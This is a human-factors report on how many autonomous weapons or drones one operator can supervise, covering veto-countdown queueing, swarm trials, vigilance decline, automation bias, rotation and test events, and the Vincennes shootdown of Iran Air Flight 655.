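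The result depends heavily on how long a check takes. If each check takes 25 seconds instead of 20, the maximum number of weapons the operator can supervise while staying below 70% drops from eight to six. If it takes 15 seconds, the maximum rises to 11. A military that measures checking times with fresh operators and clear pictures will therefore tend to assign too many weapons to each person.

The 70% threshold also lowers the first fan-out estimate, from five robots to three. Each robot needs 30 seconds of the operator's time out of every 150, so five robots keep the operator busy 100% of the time, four 80%, and three 60%. The formula with 30 seconds of waiting also gives three.

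The 70% figure is useful for a first estimate, but the evidence doesn't justify treating it as a sharp line between safe and dangerous. Cummings and Guerlain tested only three different numbers of missiles, and their participants were redirecting missiles, not vetoing attacks. An average can also hide the minutes in which an operator has far too much to do.

### When several engagements come at once

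Suppose eight munitions each need a 20-second check every four minutes, and each veto countdown lasts 60 seconds. If the notices arrive exactly 30 seconds apart, the operator finishes each check 10 seconds before the next notice and is busy 67% of the time.

Now suppose the notices arrive at random moments, at the same average rate. Sometimes two or three arrive close together, and the later ones have to wait even if the operator was free a minute earlier. The table shows what happens if the operator takes the notices in order and each check lasts exactly 20 seconds. To finish within the 60-second countdown, the operator has to start a check within 40 seconds.

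| Weapons | Operator busy | Average wait before a check starts | Checks that finish too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 5 seconds | 1% |
| 6 | 50% | 10 seconds | 5% |
| 8 | 67% | 20 seconds | 17% |
| 9 | 75% | 30 seconds | 28% |
| 10 | 83% | 50 seconds | 44% |
| 11 | 92% | 110 seconds | 67% |

With 12 weapons, the queue keeps growing as long as notices arrive at this rate. The lower rows are somewhat pessimistic, because a sensible operator would skip notices whose countdown had already ended. But the operator in the table also never gets tired, gets distracted or overlooks a notice.

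The average wait grows faster and faster as the operator's spare time runs out, with no sudden change at 70%. Going from four weapons to six adds 5 seconds to the wait, while going from nine to eleven adds 80. With eight weapons, the operator passes the 70% test but still leaves one attack in six without a finished check. To have operators finish 95% of checks in time, a military would have to stop at about six weapons per operator, half the number that the operator's total time seems to allow.

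Random arrival is still an optimistic assumption, because engagements tend to cluster. Munitions searching the same area will find the same convoy, and an enemy who fires missiles at a ship will probably fire several at once. If all eight munitions send their notices together, the operator finishes the first check after 20 seconds, the third after 60 and the eighth after 160. Five of the eight attacks go ahead before the operator has finished checking them. Yet if this happened every four minutes, the operator's average utilisation would be only 67%. If each attack needed the operator's approval, the same five would be delayed instead, and some of the targets would escape.

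A military can reduce the damage by having the software sort notices by the time left on each countdown, so that a munition with 15 seconds left comes before one with 50. Sorting doesn't help when all eight deadlines are identical. The software could also stagger the attacks, but this would give the later targets time to scatter. Or it could combine the eight notices into one picture of the whole convoy. An operator might check that picture in 30 seconds, but a bus is easier to miss among eight lorries than on its own.

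Adding a second operator is the most direct remedy. Two people working through the same queue would finish six of the eight checks within a minute, but agreeing on who takes which notice would also take time. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that experienced drone operators generally did better as a team than one person handling the same number of vehicles. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because team members then had to coordinate. Eight munitions attacking one convoy are such a case, so a second operator might help less than the estimate above suggests.

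### Why published limits range from two to fifteen

Other studies give very different limits, mostly because their operators were doing different jobs. The first and fifth rows of the table come from Porat and colleagues, and the others come from the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues.

| What one person did | Number of vehicles |
|---|---|
| Check that drones' systems were working | 15 |
| Redirect cruise missiles in flight | 12 |
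| Set goals for munitions that searched and divided up the work themselves | 8 |
| Run an attack on air defences with armed drones | 5 |
| Manage the missions and cameras of reconnaissance drones | 3 |
| Navigate small drones and operate their cameras | 2, if the automation is reliable |

The figure of 15 drones in the first row is for monitoring their health, which is what Porat and colleagues meant by "supervise". Only five operators took part. They began by comparing 13 readings with a paper checklist, and reached 15 drones after the researchers had added automation and better displays. A manufacturer could truthfully cite this result to say that one person can supervise 15 drones, but the operators did not have to judge targets. Checking what a weapon is about to attack is closer to managing a reconnaissance drone's camera, for which the limit was three.

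Cummings, Bruni and colleagues explain the range with three nested tasks: keeping the vehicle in stable flight, navigating, and managing the mission. A person can handle more vehicles as software takes over more of these tasks. But monitoring a weapon is part of managing the mission, and better autopilots don't shorten the time an operator needs to recognise an object such as a bus.

Even an operator with enough time to answer every request may not judge each one. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe experiments by Dunlap and colleagues in which software proposed plans for four, six or eight armed drones, and an operator accepted, rejected or replaced each plan. Operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and under the higher levels of automation they destroyed more things that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

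### One commander and a swarm

US civil rules still allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations. Military researchers have gone far beyond that limit with swarms, large groups of robots that coordinate among themselves. The commander gives an order such as "survey this building" to a group rather than to each robot, and software decides which robots go and how they get there.

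The largest field test with published workload data comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final exercise, held at a mock town on a US Army base in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, with symbols for the drones and ground robots. On one shift, a single commander sent out 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

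Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. An algorithm used these data to estimate their workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates were in overload. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!"

Here too, workload was sometimes well above the average. On a day when visitors came to watch, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16.2% of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest unbroken overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came on another day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders to only 30 simulated vehicles. How well the system was working evidently affected workload at least as much as the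 size of the swarm did.

The measurements have serious gaps. The researchers measured only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. The headset had no eye tracker, so for visual workload they used an average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone. Visual workload may be the part that grows most when someone has to watch a hundred robots. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload, so the overload figures could be too high or too low.

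The commanders' later comments are more useful for designing a monitoring process. One felt "red lined" when he had to select vehicles one by one because he could not trust the software to choose them. Once, he had to pick out only simulated drones, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. Monitoring a weapon is much like this, since the operator has to examine individual machines and a mistake can hurt someone. He said the team was "flying blind" at another point, when it kept giving orders although the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

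#### A 2026 test of watching a swarm

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

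Changes of two or four drones between clips had little consistent effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, participants were less accurate than when they had already been watching a swarm of the larger size. They were slightly more accurate after a drop of eight or more. After a small drop, they tended to rate their workload higher than the new number of drones alone would explain, as if the effort of the previous clip had carried over.

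The participants were not trained operators, and the results are modest patterns in averages from two small groups. Hunt and colleagues also note that software could often report a lost drone automatically. Still, a commander who receives eight more munitions mid-mission could reasonably keep them from attacking for the first minute. The operator's limit also shouldn't be a fixed number of drones, since Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for different tasks and displays.

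### Whether anyone judges each engagement

The OFFSET commanders did not have to judge whether each target was real. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and bombs. When a robot's camera read a tag, the software looked up what it stood for and triggered any response the vehicle had to make. A tag is far easier to recognise than a person with a rifle, and real civilians don't carry tags identifying them as non-combatants. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload.

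The commanders also had little chance to see for themselves. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video not very useful outdoors because the pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them, and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no connection. The exercises show that one trained person can direct about 100 robots, but they don't show that this person can check what each one is about to attack.

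One operator is unlikely to be able to check every target that a large group of drones finds. Suppose 100 armed drones each find one target during a 20-minute flight, so that a new target appears every 12 seconds on average. If each check takes 20 seconds, checking all the targets takes 2,000 seconds, but the flight lasts only 1,200. An operator who spends at most 70% of the flight on checks can check 42 targets. Three operators could check all 100, each spending about 56% of the flight on checks, provided that the targets don't appear in clusters and the video works.

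People can catch a swarm's mistakes when they have time to look at individual reports. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes DARPA trials in which a single supervisor oversaw a team of robots exploring underground and noticed some of them giving wrong locations and types for objects they had found. But the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the research team improved its tools. The supervisor could also correct a wrong report later, whereas an error by a drone that has begun its dive must be corrected immediately.

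A commander can still limit what a large swarm is permitted to do before the attack, and stop all the drones with one order during it. But the commander has to see a reason to give that order, and a single drone diving at a tractor is easy to miss among 99 others.

For a person to judge every engagement, the swarm would have to attack no faster than people can check targets. With 20-second checks, each operator can clear about two attacks a minute. One operator would then need 50 minutes to clear 100 targets, but the drones in this example can fly for only 20. A military that wants all 100 attacks in one flight has to add operators or accept that the drones will hit most of the targets without anyone checking them.

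## Why attention fails and what keeps operators alert

Unlike the operator in the queueing example, real operators get tired and look away. Too little work can cause this as well as too much. A crew may watch a gun for weeks without a wrong engagement, and then have a few seconds to notice one.

People often use "complacency" to describe three different problems that can keep an operator from catching a weapon's error. Suppose a ship's gun has classified the ship's own helicopter as a missile. One operator misses the error because he is three hours into a dull watch and is no longer really looking at the screen. Another believes the label because the gun has always been right before. A third has doubts, but she has let the software sort the tracks for so long that she can no longer identify the object from its speed, height and course. A break might have helped the first operator, but it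 would have done little for the other two.

### Attention over a quiet watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to care, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test Mackworth built. A pointer moved round a blank white dial in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the person watching had to report each skip.

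*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy in Mackworth's test fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern of decline, with at least half of the total loss in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) adds that feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a commander achieves very little by telling the crew to stay alert.

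It matters what exactly declines. Operators may get worse at telling wrong engagements from right ones, or they may see as much as before but want more evidence before they object. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory:

sensitivity = z(share of wrong engagements stopped) − z(share of right engagements stopped)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose that at the start of a watch an operator stops 80% of wrong engagements and 5% of right ones. An hour later, the operator stops only 70% of the wrong ones. The table uses invented figures to show three ways this could have happened.

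| State of the operator | Wrong engagements stopped | Right engagements stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, at the start of the watch | 80% | 5% |
| Sees as well as before, but wants more evidence | 70% | 2.5% |
| Tells wrong from right less well | 70% | 5% |
| Looks away one-eighth of the time | 70% | 4.4% |

In the second row, the crew's mistaken aborts have halved. A commander who counted only those would conclude that the operator was improving.

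Early researchers thought that watchers became more cautious when events came slowly and lost sensitivity when they came fast. Klein and Feltmate report that the loss of sensitivity is now in dispute. One reason is that people raised few false alarms in so many of the experiments. Another is that they may have stopped looking, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. Weapon operators usually wait a long time between events, so caution and looking away are probably the bigger dangers for them.

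Some researchers doubt that laboratory results on attention apply to real work, because laboratory tasks, such as watching a blank dial, don't resemble real jobs. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes the disagreement. Hancock blames the decline in attention on typical laboratory displays, which leave people bored and without a sense of control. Warm and colleagues hold that automation itself makes the decline more likely, however good the display, because people monitor the machine instead of controlling it.

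More realistic tasks give mixed results. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty took longer and longer to spot pop-up targets, and the researchers suggested limiting such duty to an hour or less. But in experiments by Adams and colleagues, people who watched complex displays with 6 to 36 sources of signals showed little or no decline over several hours. They still missed many signals throughout, so steady performance does not prove that a monitoring process works.

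### Four hours with almost nothing to do

The closest experiment to an uneventful shift supervising armed drones is reported in Hart (2010), *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, and was run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tested 39 people in groups of three and yielded complete data for 30. They were 19 to 32 years old, and 43% had military experience. Each spent four hours in a simulation, supervising an uncrewed boat, two search aircraft and an armed helicopter.

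The vehicles moved and searched by themselves. The software prompted the participant to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Only four targets were hidden on the map, and one became possible to find each hour. Participants could use the internet, their phones and their books, eat snacks, and talk to the two people beside them. The best performer would win a $250 gift card.

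The required tasks took up less than 2% of the time. Participants invented more work for themselves, such as extra searches and changes of plan, and all three groups ended up busy for about 11% of the time. Even so, Hart found from video recordings that they gave the mission their full attention for only 34% of the time on average. They watched while doing something else, such as eating, for another 22%, and paid no attention for 44%. Full attention fell significantly over the first three hours and then levelled off.

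According to *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, the published article on the experiment, people's reaction times to prompts from the system generally decreased over the same four hours. A person who has stopped watching can evidently still respond to a prompt, but that is little help if the weapon attacks the wrong target without giving one.

The eight best performers coped in different ways. The winner, a 19-year-old student who didn't play video games, gave the mission her full attention 75% of the time, in a room where hardly anyone spoke. The runner-up spent about two hours in a heated political debate with another participant, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour and scored almost as well. Three of the eight paid less attention than the average participant, and Hart credits their success to well-timed switching between the mission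 and their distractions.

Low workload did not necessarily mean poor performance. Hart compared the results with an earlier experiment on the same simulator, in which people were busy 30% to 70% of the time. More than a third of the 30 people in the quiet experiment destroyed every hostile target, which nobody in the busy one had done. But five destroyed none, whereas everyone in the busy one had destroyed at least one.

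This comparison is loose, since the quiet sessions had two hostile targets in four hours and the busy ones had five in ten minutes. A more serious problem is that the armed helicopter fired only after the participant approved the launch, so distraction could delay a correct attack but could not let a wrong one through. The scores also rewarded finding and destroying targets quickly. Hart's conclusion that distraction need not harm performance is therefore weak evidence about supervised weapons, which fire unless the operator vetoes the attack.

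The runner-up, for example, returned to the screen about every 86 seconds and looked away for 37% of the session. If his gaps were all equally long, each lasted about 32 seconds. A 60-second veto countdown could not begin and end within such a gap, but about one in five 15-second countdowns would, which makes his method unsuitable for a weapon with so short a countdown.

### Trusting the machine too much

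Automation bias can affect operators who are wide awake. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Students performed a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with it responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

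An operator supervising a weapon can make both kinds of mistake. They may not check a target because no alarm has sounded, or may approve an attack because the software recommends it.

Operators are more likely to trust a machine too much when they have other tasks. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had people monitor an automated engine display that failed once in 30 minutes. As *Vigilance and Sustained Attention* summarises the results, people who were also steering and managing fuel caught the failure more often when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the engine display to watch did equally well early and late. It is partly sensible for someone with three jobs to neglect the one that a reliable machine seems to be doing, but supervising a weapon consists of waiting for the rare case in which the machine is wrong.

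In one of two 2024 studies that directly tested trust in military AI, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Because the study compared different people, it doesn't prove that a short course would make an operator's judgement worse. Still, a military that gives its operators a short course on the software should check how it affects their judgement.

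Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one again without its mark, and had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The researchers had told participants that the robot could be wrong, and had shown them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians. Even so, when the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

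The participants were not drone crews, and they relied on fading memories of pictures they had seen for less than a second. An operator with live video has better grounds for sticking to their own judgment. But real targeting software would come with a record of being right, which would give operators a reason for trust that the participants did not have with the robot.

Software developers now face a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person for permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who answer one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It also cites evidence that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. It is a position paper and reports no experiment on weapons,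 but its account fits an operator who has approved 200 correct attacks in a row.

### What people lose by only watching

Even an operator who is alert and suspicious may be unable to judge the target. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed one reason in an experiment where people chose routes with the help of software that later failed. People who had left the choices to the software understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working out the choices to watching the software make them.

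Operators can regain awareness lost in this way within minutes, if they have that long, but skill takes longer to lose and to regain. The clearest recent figures come from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot certain growths in the bowel. Doctors found these growths in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study, published in 2025, compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

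In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which is that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill at all. A navy can expect the same once the older crew members who sorted tracks by hand retire, leaving sailors who have only ever seen tracks that a computer had already labelled.

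### Short watches and rotation

Rest has the best evidence of any remedy for declining attention. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes 14 experiments that a US Army research unit ran in the early 1960s with about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up one after another, and pressed a button when a lamp failed to light.

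In one experiment, 20 trainees spent 90 minutes watching for lamp failures without a break, while another 20 had a ten-minute break outside the booth after each of the first two half hours. The trainees with breaks kept up a high, almost constant detection rate, while the rate of those without breaks fell markedly. The result was the same whether lamps failed six or 24 times an hour.

A deployed weapon keeps running while its operator rests, so someone else has to take over. With half an hour on and ten minutes off, four people can staff three consoles. A single console needs a second person to relieve the first, and with half-hour turns, operators switch 48 times a day. If each newcomer needs two minutes to grasp what the weapon is doing, the console has a poorly informed operator for 96 minutes a day. Crews can reduce this risk by having the newcomer watch alongside for a few minutes before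 taking over, and by never switching operators during an engagement.

Sleep matters at least as much as the length of the watch, and rotating operators every half hour will not make up for two nights without sleep. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections in a simulated radar task fell from 100% after six hours without sleep to 70% after 66 hours. The chapter also reports that lack of sleep does the most damage in the early morning.

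### A second operator

The benefit of putting a second person at the console depends on what that person does. Bergum and Lehr compared trainees who watched for failed lamps on their own with pairs who shared a booth. Pairs who were free to tell each other about failed lamps kept up a high rate of detection as a team for 90 minutes. Pairs who could talk about anything except the lamps declined much like people watching alone, and their individual scores were not significantly better.

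Two operators can do better than one because either may catch what the other misses, but if both see the same false label, both may believe it. The second operator helps more if they have a separate source of information, such as the flight schedule or another camera, and the authority to stop an attack alone. If both had to agree before stopping an attack, they would be slower than one person and would stop fewer wrong engagements.

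The research on teams is inconsistent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists several experiments in which teams detected more than individuals, others in which they had no advantage, and one in which the team did worse. In an experiment by Klinger, another person's presence helped only if that person could see how well the watcher was doing, which may explain the inconsistency. Bergum and Lehr likewise found that supervision was among the three most effective measures they tested, along with rest and working in pairs. A second operator probably helps more by checking the first operator's performance than by just being present.

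Adding a second operator is the most expensive remedy because it doubles the crew at the console, and an armoured vehicle may have no seat for the extra person. A cheaper arrangement is one supervisor for several consoles, who joins an operator whenever a weapon proposes an attack, but the supervisor cannot join every operator if several weapons propose attacks at once.

### Practice in manual control

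If watching erodes awareness, some hands-on work should restore it. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same kind of engine display. During the first 40 minutes, all participants were poor at noticing automation failures. Some of them then took over the engine task for ten minutes before handing it back to the software. Afterwards, they noticed significantly more failures than participants whose display had stayed automatic throughout.

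Ten minutes of manual practice is well worth the time. An operator supervising a reconnaissance munition could occasionally take over its camera to find and classify vehicles while the software kept flying. A ship's crew can't practise by hand against a supersonic missile, so it would have to use recorded or simulated tracks. The practice should involve the judgement that the operator may one day have to make, such as whether a vehicle is a fire engine or a missile launcher. An hour of steering a drone by joystick won't train that judgement.

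An operator who is classifying tracks by hand for one weapon is not watching the others, so a crew could schedule manual practice for when the weapon is switched off or somebody else has the watch. To keep up their skills over months, operators also need regular sessions without the software's labels, with somebody scoring the results, because they may otherwise reinforce their mistakes.

### Inserted test events

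People miss rare things more often than common ones. In a simulated baggage search that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when about one image in a hundred did. Airports therefore use software that projects fictional weapons into some X-ray images and then tells the screener that it was a test. An autonomous weapon's display could test its operators in the same way, with fictional wrong engagements.

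There is decent indirect evidence that test events help operators stay alert. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and that people who practised with frequent signals still do better when signals become rare. Tests also provide feedback, which reduced the decline in detection in Mackworth's experiment. Operators rarely get feedback from real wrong engagements, because they may not find out for days that they missed one. In a small experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people who met rare failures of a computer aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always enough. Test events may therefore help against automation bias as well as drifting attention.

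If five engagements in 1,000 are wrong and a commander wants the operator to see a wrong one about once in 20, the software would have to add about 47 fictional wrong engagements as tests. Nine out of ten wrong engagements on the screen would then be tests, and an operator who knew this might be slow to stop a real one. The rule should be to abort every wrong engagement, since aborting a test does no harm.

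The test software must have no connection to the firing circuit, and any test should end as soon as a real engagement begins. Even so, an operator may spend the first seconds of a real attack responding to a simulated one. If a ship's gun crew has 4 seconds to act, taking that risk would be reckless, so the crew should run tests only while the gun cannot fire.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues played chimes at varying rates to try to get people to copy the MIT runner-up. Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes improved neither attention nor scores, and some participants wondered why they were being told to look at a screen they were already looking at.

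Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that the chimes helped the most distracted person, who scored above the average in the session with chimes and below it in the session without them. But his own score was lower with chimes than without, and the session with chimes was also his first. One person's results cannot establish whether the chimes helped.

These nine gave the task their full attention for 64% of the time, nearly twice as much as Hart's participants did in a very similar simulation. Choosing the right people might therefore help more than any chime, but no one knows how to choose them. A questionnaire on how easily people get bored did not help, since the best and the worst performer had the same score.

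### Automation that changes with workload

Adaptive automation gives operators more to do in quiet periods and takes over tasks in busy ones. The trigger for the change can be the clock, the operator's recent performance or a sensor. In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, one group took over the engine task at a fixed time and another only if they had been missing failures, and both groups improved. A timetable is much simpler to build and test than software that judges the operator, so designers should have a good reason before choosing anything more elaborate.

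Changing an operator's workload can worsen their performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people used to a slow rate of events were suddenly switched to a fast one. They detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate all along. In another experiment, people who went from two monitoring tasks to one did worse just after the change than people who had only ever had one. A surprise attack will suddenly increase the rate of events for a weapon's crew, and software that reassigns tasks at the same moment could worsen their performance further.

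Operators can also lose track of which tasks the software is doing. If it starts checking for friendly aircraft during a busy minute without telling the operator, both may do the check, and if it hands the task back without notice, nobody may do it. The software should therefore announce every change. It could take over radio logs and fuel calculations when the operator is busy, but it should never save the operator time by switching a weapon from requiring approval to firing unless vetoed, because the weapon would then no longer need an answer just when the operator is least able to object.

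### Sensors on the operator

Cameras can record where an operator looks, how often the eyelids close and how wide the pupils are. A chest strap measures heart rate and breathing, and electrodes on the scalp measure the brain's electrical activity. Software compares these readings with the operator's normal values, or with readings from people known to be tired or overloaded, and estimates the operator's state, for example as "drowsy".

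Errors arise because each of these signals has several causes. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dimmer light, and the heart beats faster under a heavy workload but also after coffee or a climb up a ladder. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) therefore combines physiological readings with data on what the operator does. An operator with a racing heart is more likely to be overloaded if they are also answering late than if they are answering promptly.

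No combination of sensors can detect how a person is reasoning. If an operator stares at a helicopter that the system has mislabeled "missile" and believes the label, the operator will still look attentive to a camera. Sensors can help with drifting attention and overload, but hardly at all with automation bias or lost skill.

The evidence that adaptive control stations improve performance is limited. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) tested one that tracked the operator's gaze in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*. Thirty volunteers supervised six simulated drones and had to find targets in photographs, 170 times in all, before each drone left the area. They completed 97.3% of these tasks with the new station and 95.4% with a conventional one, and got 90.4% and 88.4% right, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

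However, the station had four new features, and only one of them used the operator's gaze, to suggest which drone to deal with first. The others showed how much time was left or turned parts of the screen red when it was running out. The gain of two percentage points may have come entirely from these time displays and warnings.

The share of a sensor's warnings that are false also depends on the operator. Suppose a sensor checks once a minute, detects 90% of inattentive minutes and wrongly flags 5% of attentive ones. Over four hours with an operator who is inattentive 10% of the time, it gives about 22 correct warnings and 11 false ones. With an operator as distracted as the average participant in Hart's experiment, it gives about 95 correct warnings and 7 false ones. Although most of these warnings are correct, a commander who receives a hundred in one watch needs to replace the operator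 or change the job.

The system's response after an inattention warning matters more than the warning itself, and it should depend on the weapon. If the operator of a loitering munition seems inattentive, the software can ask a question that requires a look at the screen, such as which vehicle the munition is following. If nobody answers, it can require approval for every attack until somebody does. A false warning would then delay an attack or let a lorry escape. A ship could be lost if its gun held fire whenever a camera lost sight of the operator's eyes, so the software should call another crew member and leave the gun in its current mode. If the sensor fails or a gas mask hides the operator's face, the software should react as it would to an inattentive operator, because it has no evidence that the operator is attentive.

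The sensor also has to detect inattention before the engagement is over. Eyelid measurements take about a minute to reveal drowsiness, which is too slow for a 15-second veto countdown. A gaze tracker can detect within a second or two whether anyone is looking at a particular part of the screen. Where the threat allows the delay, the software could start each countdown only once the operator has looked at the notice, so that a countdown could never run out and permit an attack while the notice went unviewed.

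## What accidents with supervised air defences show

Most of the evidence on operators' attention comes from simulations in which no lives were at risk. Air defences have been used in the field for longer than any other supervised weapon, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their accidents almost minute by minute. In some accidents, the weapon selected the wrong target and its operator did not stop it. A better veto or abort might have prevented these failures of supervision. In others, the crew misidentified an aircraft and ordered the weapon to attack it, so there was no weapon error for anyone to veto.

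### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and has an automatic mode. The section on the system's settings is blank in the published inquiry, but the inquiry records that Captain Will Rogers decided to attack and turned the firing key, and that a crew member pressed the button that authorised the launch. It also records one weapon in automatic mode, a Phalanx, which the crew had set to hold fire.

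Rogers had reason to fear waiting too long. A year earlier, the captain of USS Stark, another American warship in the Gulf, had held fire on an Iraqi jet, which then fired two missiles that killed 37 of his crew. The Stark's Phalanx was on standby. After that attack, the US gave its captains in the Gulf more freedom to shoot first.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's computers. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

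| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new aircraft 47 miles away, with the civilian transponder code 6760 | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still code 6760 | Reported a military code and tagged the aircraft as an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
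| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept sending warnings |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Reported that the aircraft was descending; Rogers decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Launched two missiles |

The F-14 label probably came from a parked military aircraft's transponder. An operator was querying transponders with a device that did not follow the airliner automatically, and for almost 90 seconds he left it pointed near Bandar Abbas airport, which airliners shared with fighters. Radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, so the device could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded a military code for the airliner.

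It is harder to explain why a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, because his readout showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort what they see to fit what they expect. He may also have confused range with altitude, or called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

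About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the order to fire, but Rogers knew of the possible threat for only the last 3 minutes and 40 seconds. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other that books fell off the desks. He kept his screen on the boats and relied on his air-defence officer, who passed on a report that the aircraft was descending without checking the readout in front of him.

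Checking the aircraft's altitude was the simplest safeguard available, but the large screens that Rogers and his officers shared could not show altitude in real time. An arrow marking the aircraft as climbing would have contradicted the shouted reports that it was descending. According to the US Department of Defense, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either error decided the outcome. He thought the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile anyway, because it had left an airfield that fighters used, was heading for the ship and did not answer. He may be right about the F-14 label, since a fighter can send a civilian code. He is less convincing about altitude, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles for lack of confirming evidence. General George Crist, who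 commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal.

The crew also misread the airliner's silence. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners, so an aircraft that needed a warning was almost always military. But the pilot was busy with the climb and was probably not listening on the emergency channel. Even if he had been, he might not have known the warnings were for him, because they addressed an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, recommended that future warnings include the transponder code, which a pilot would recognise as his own.

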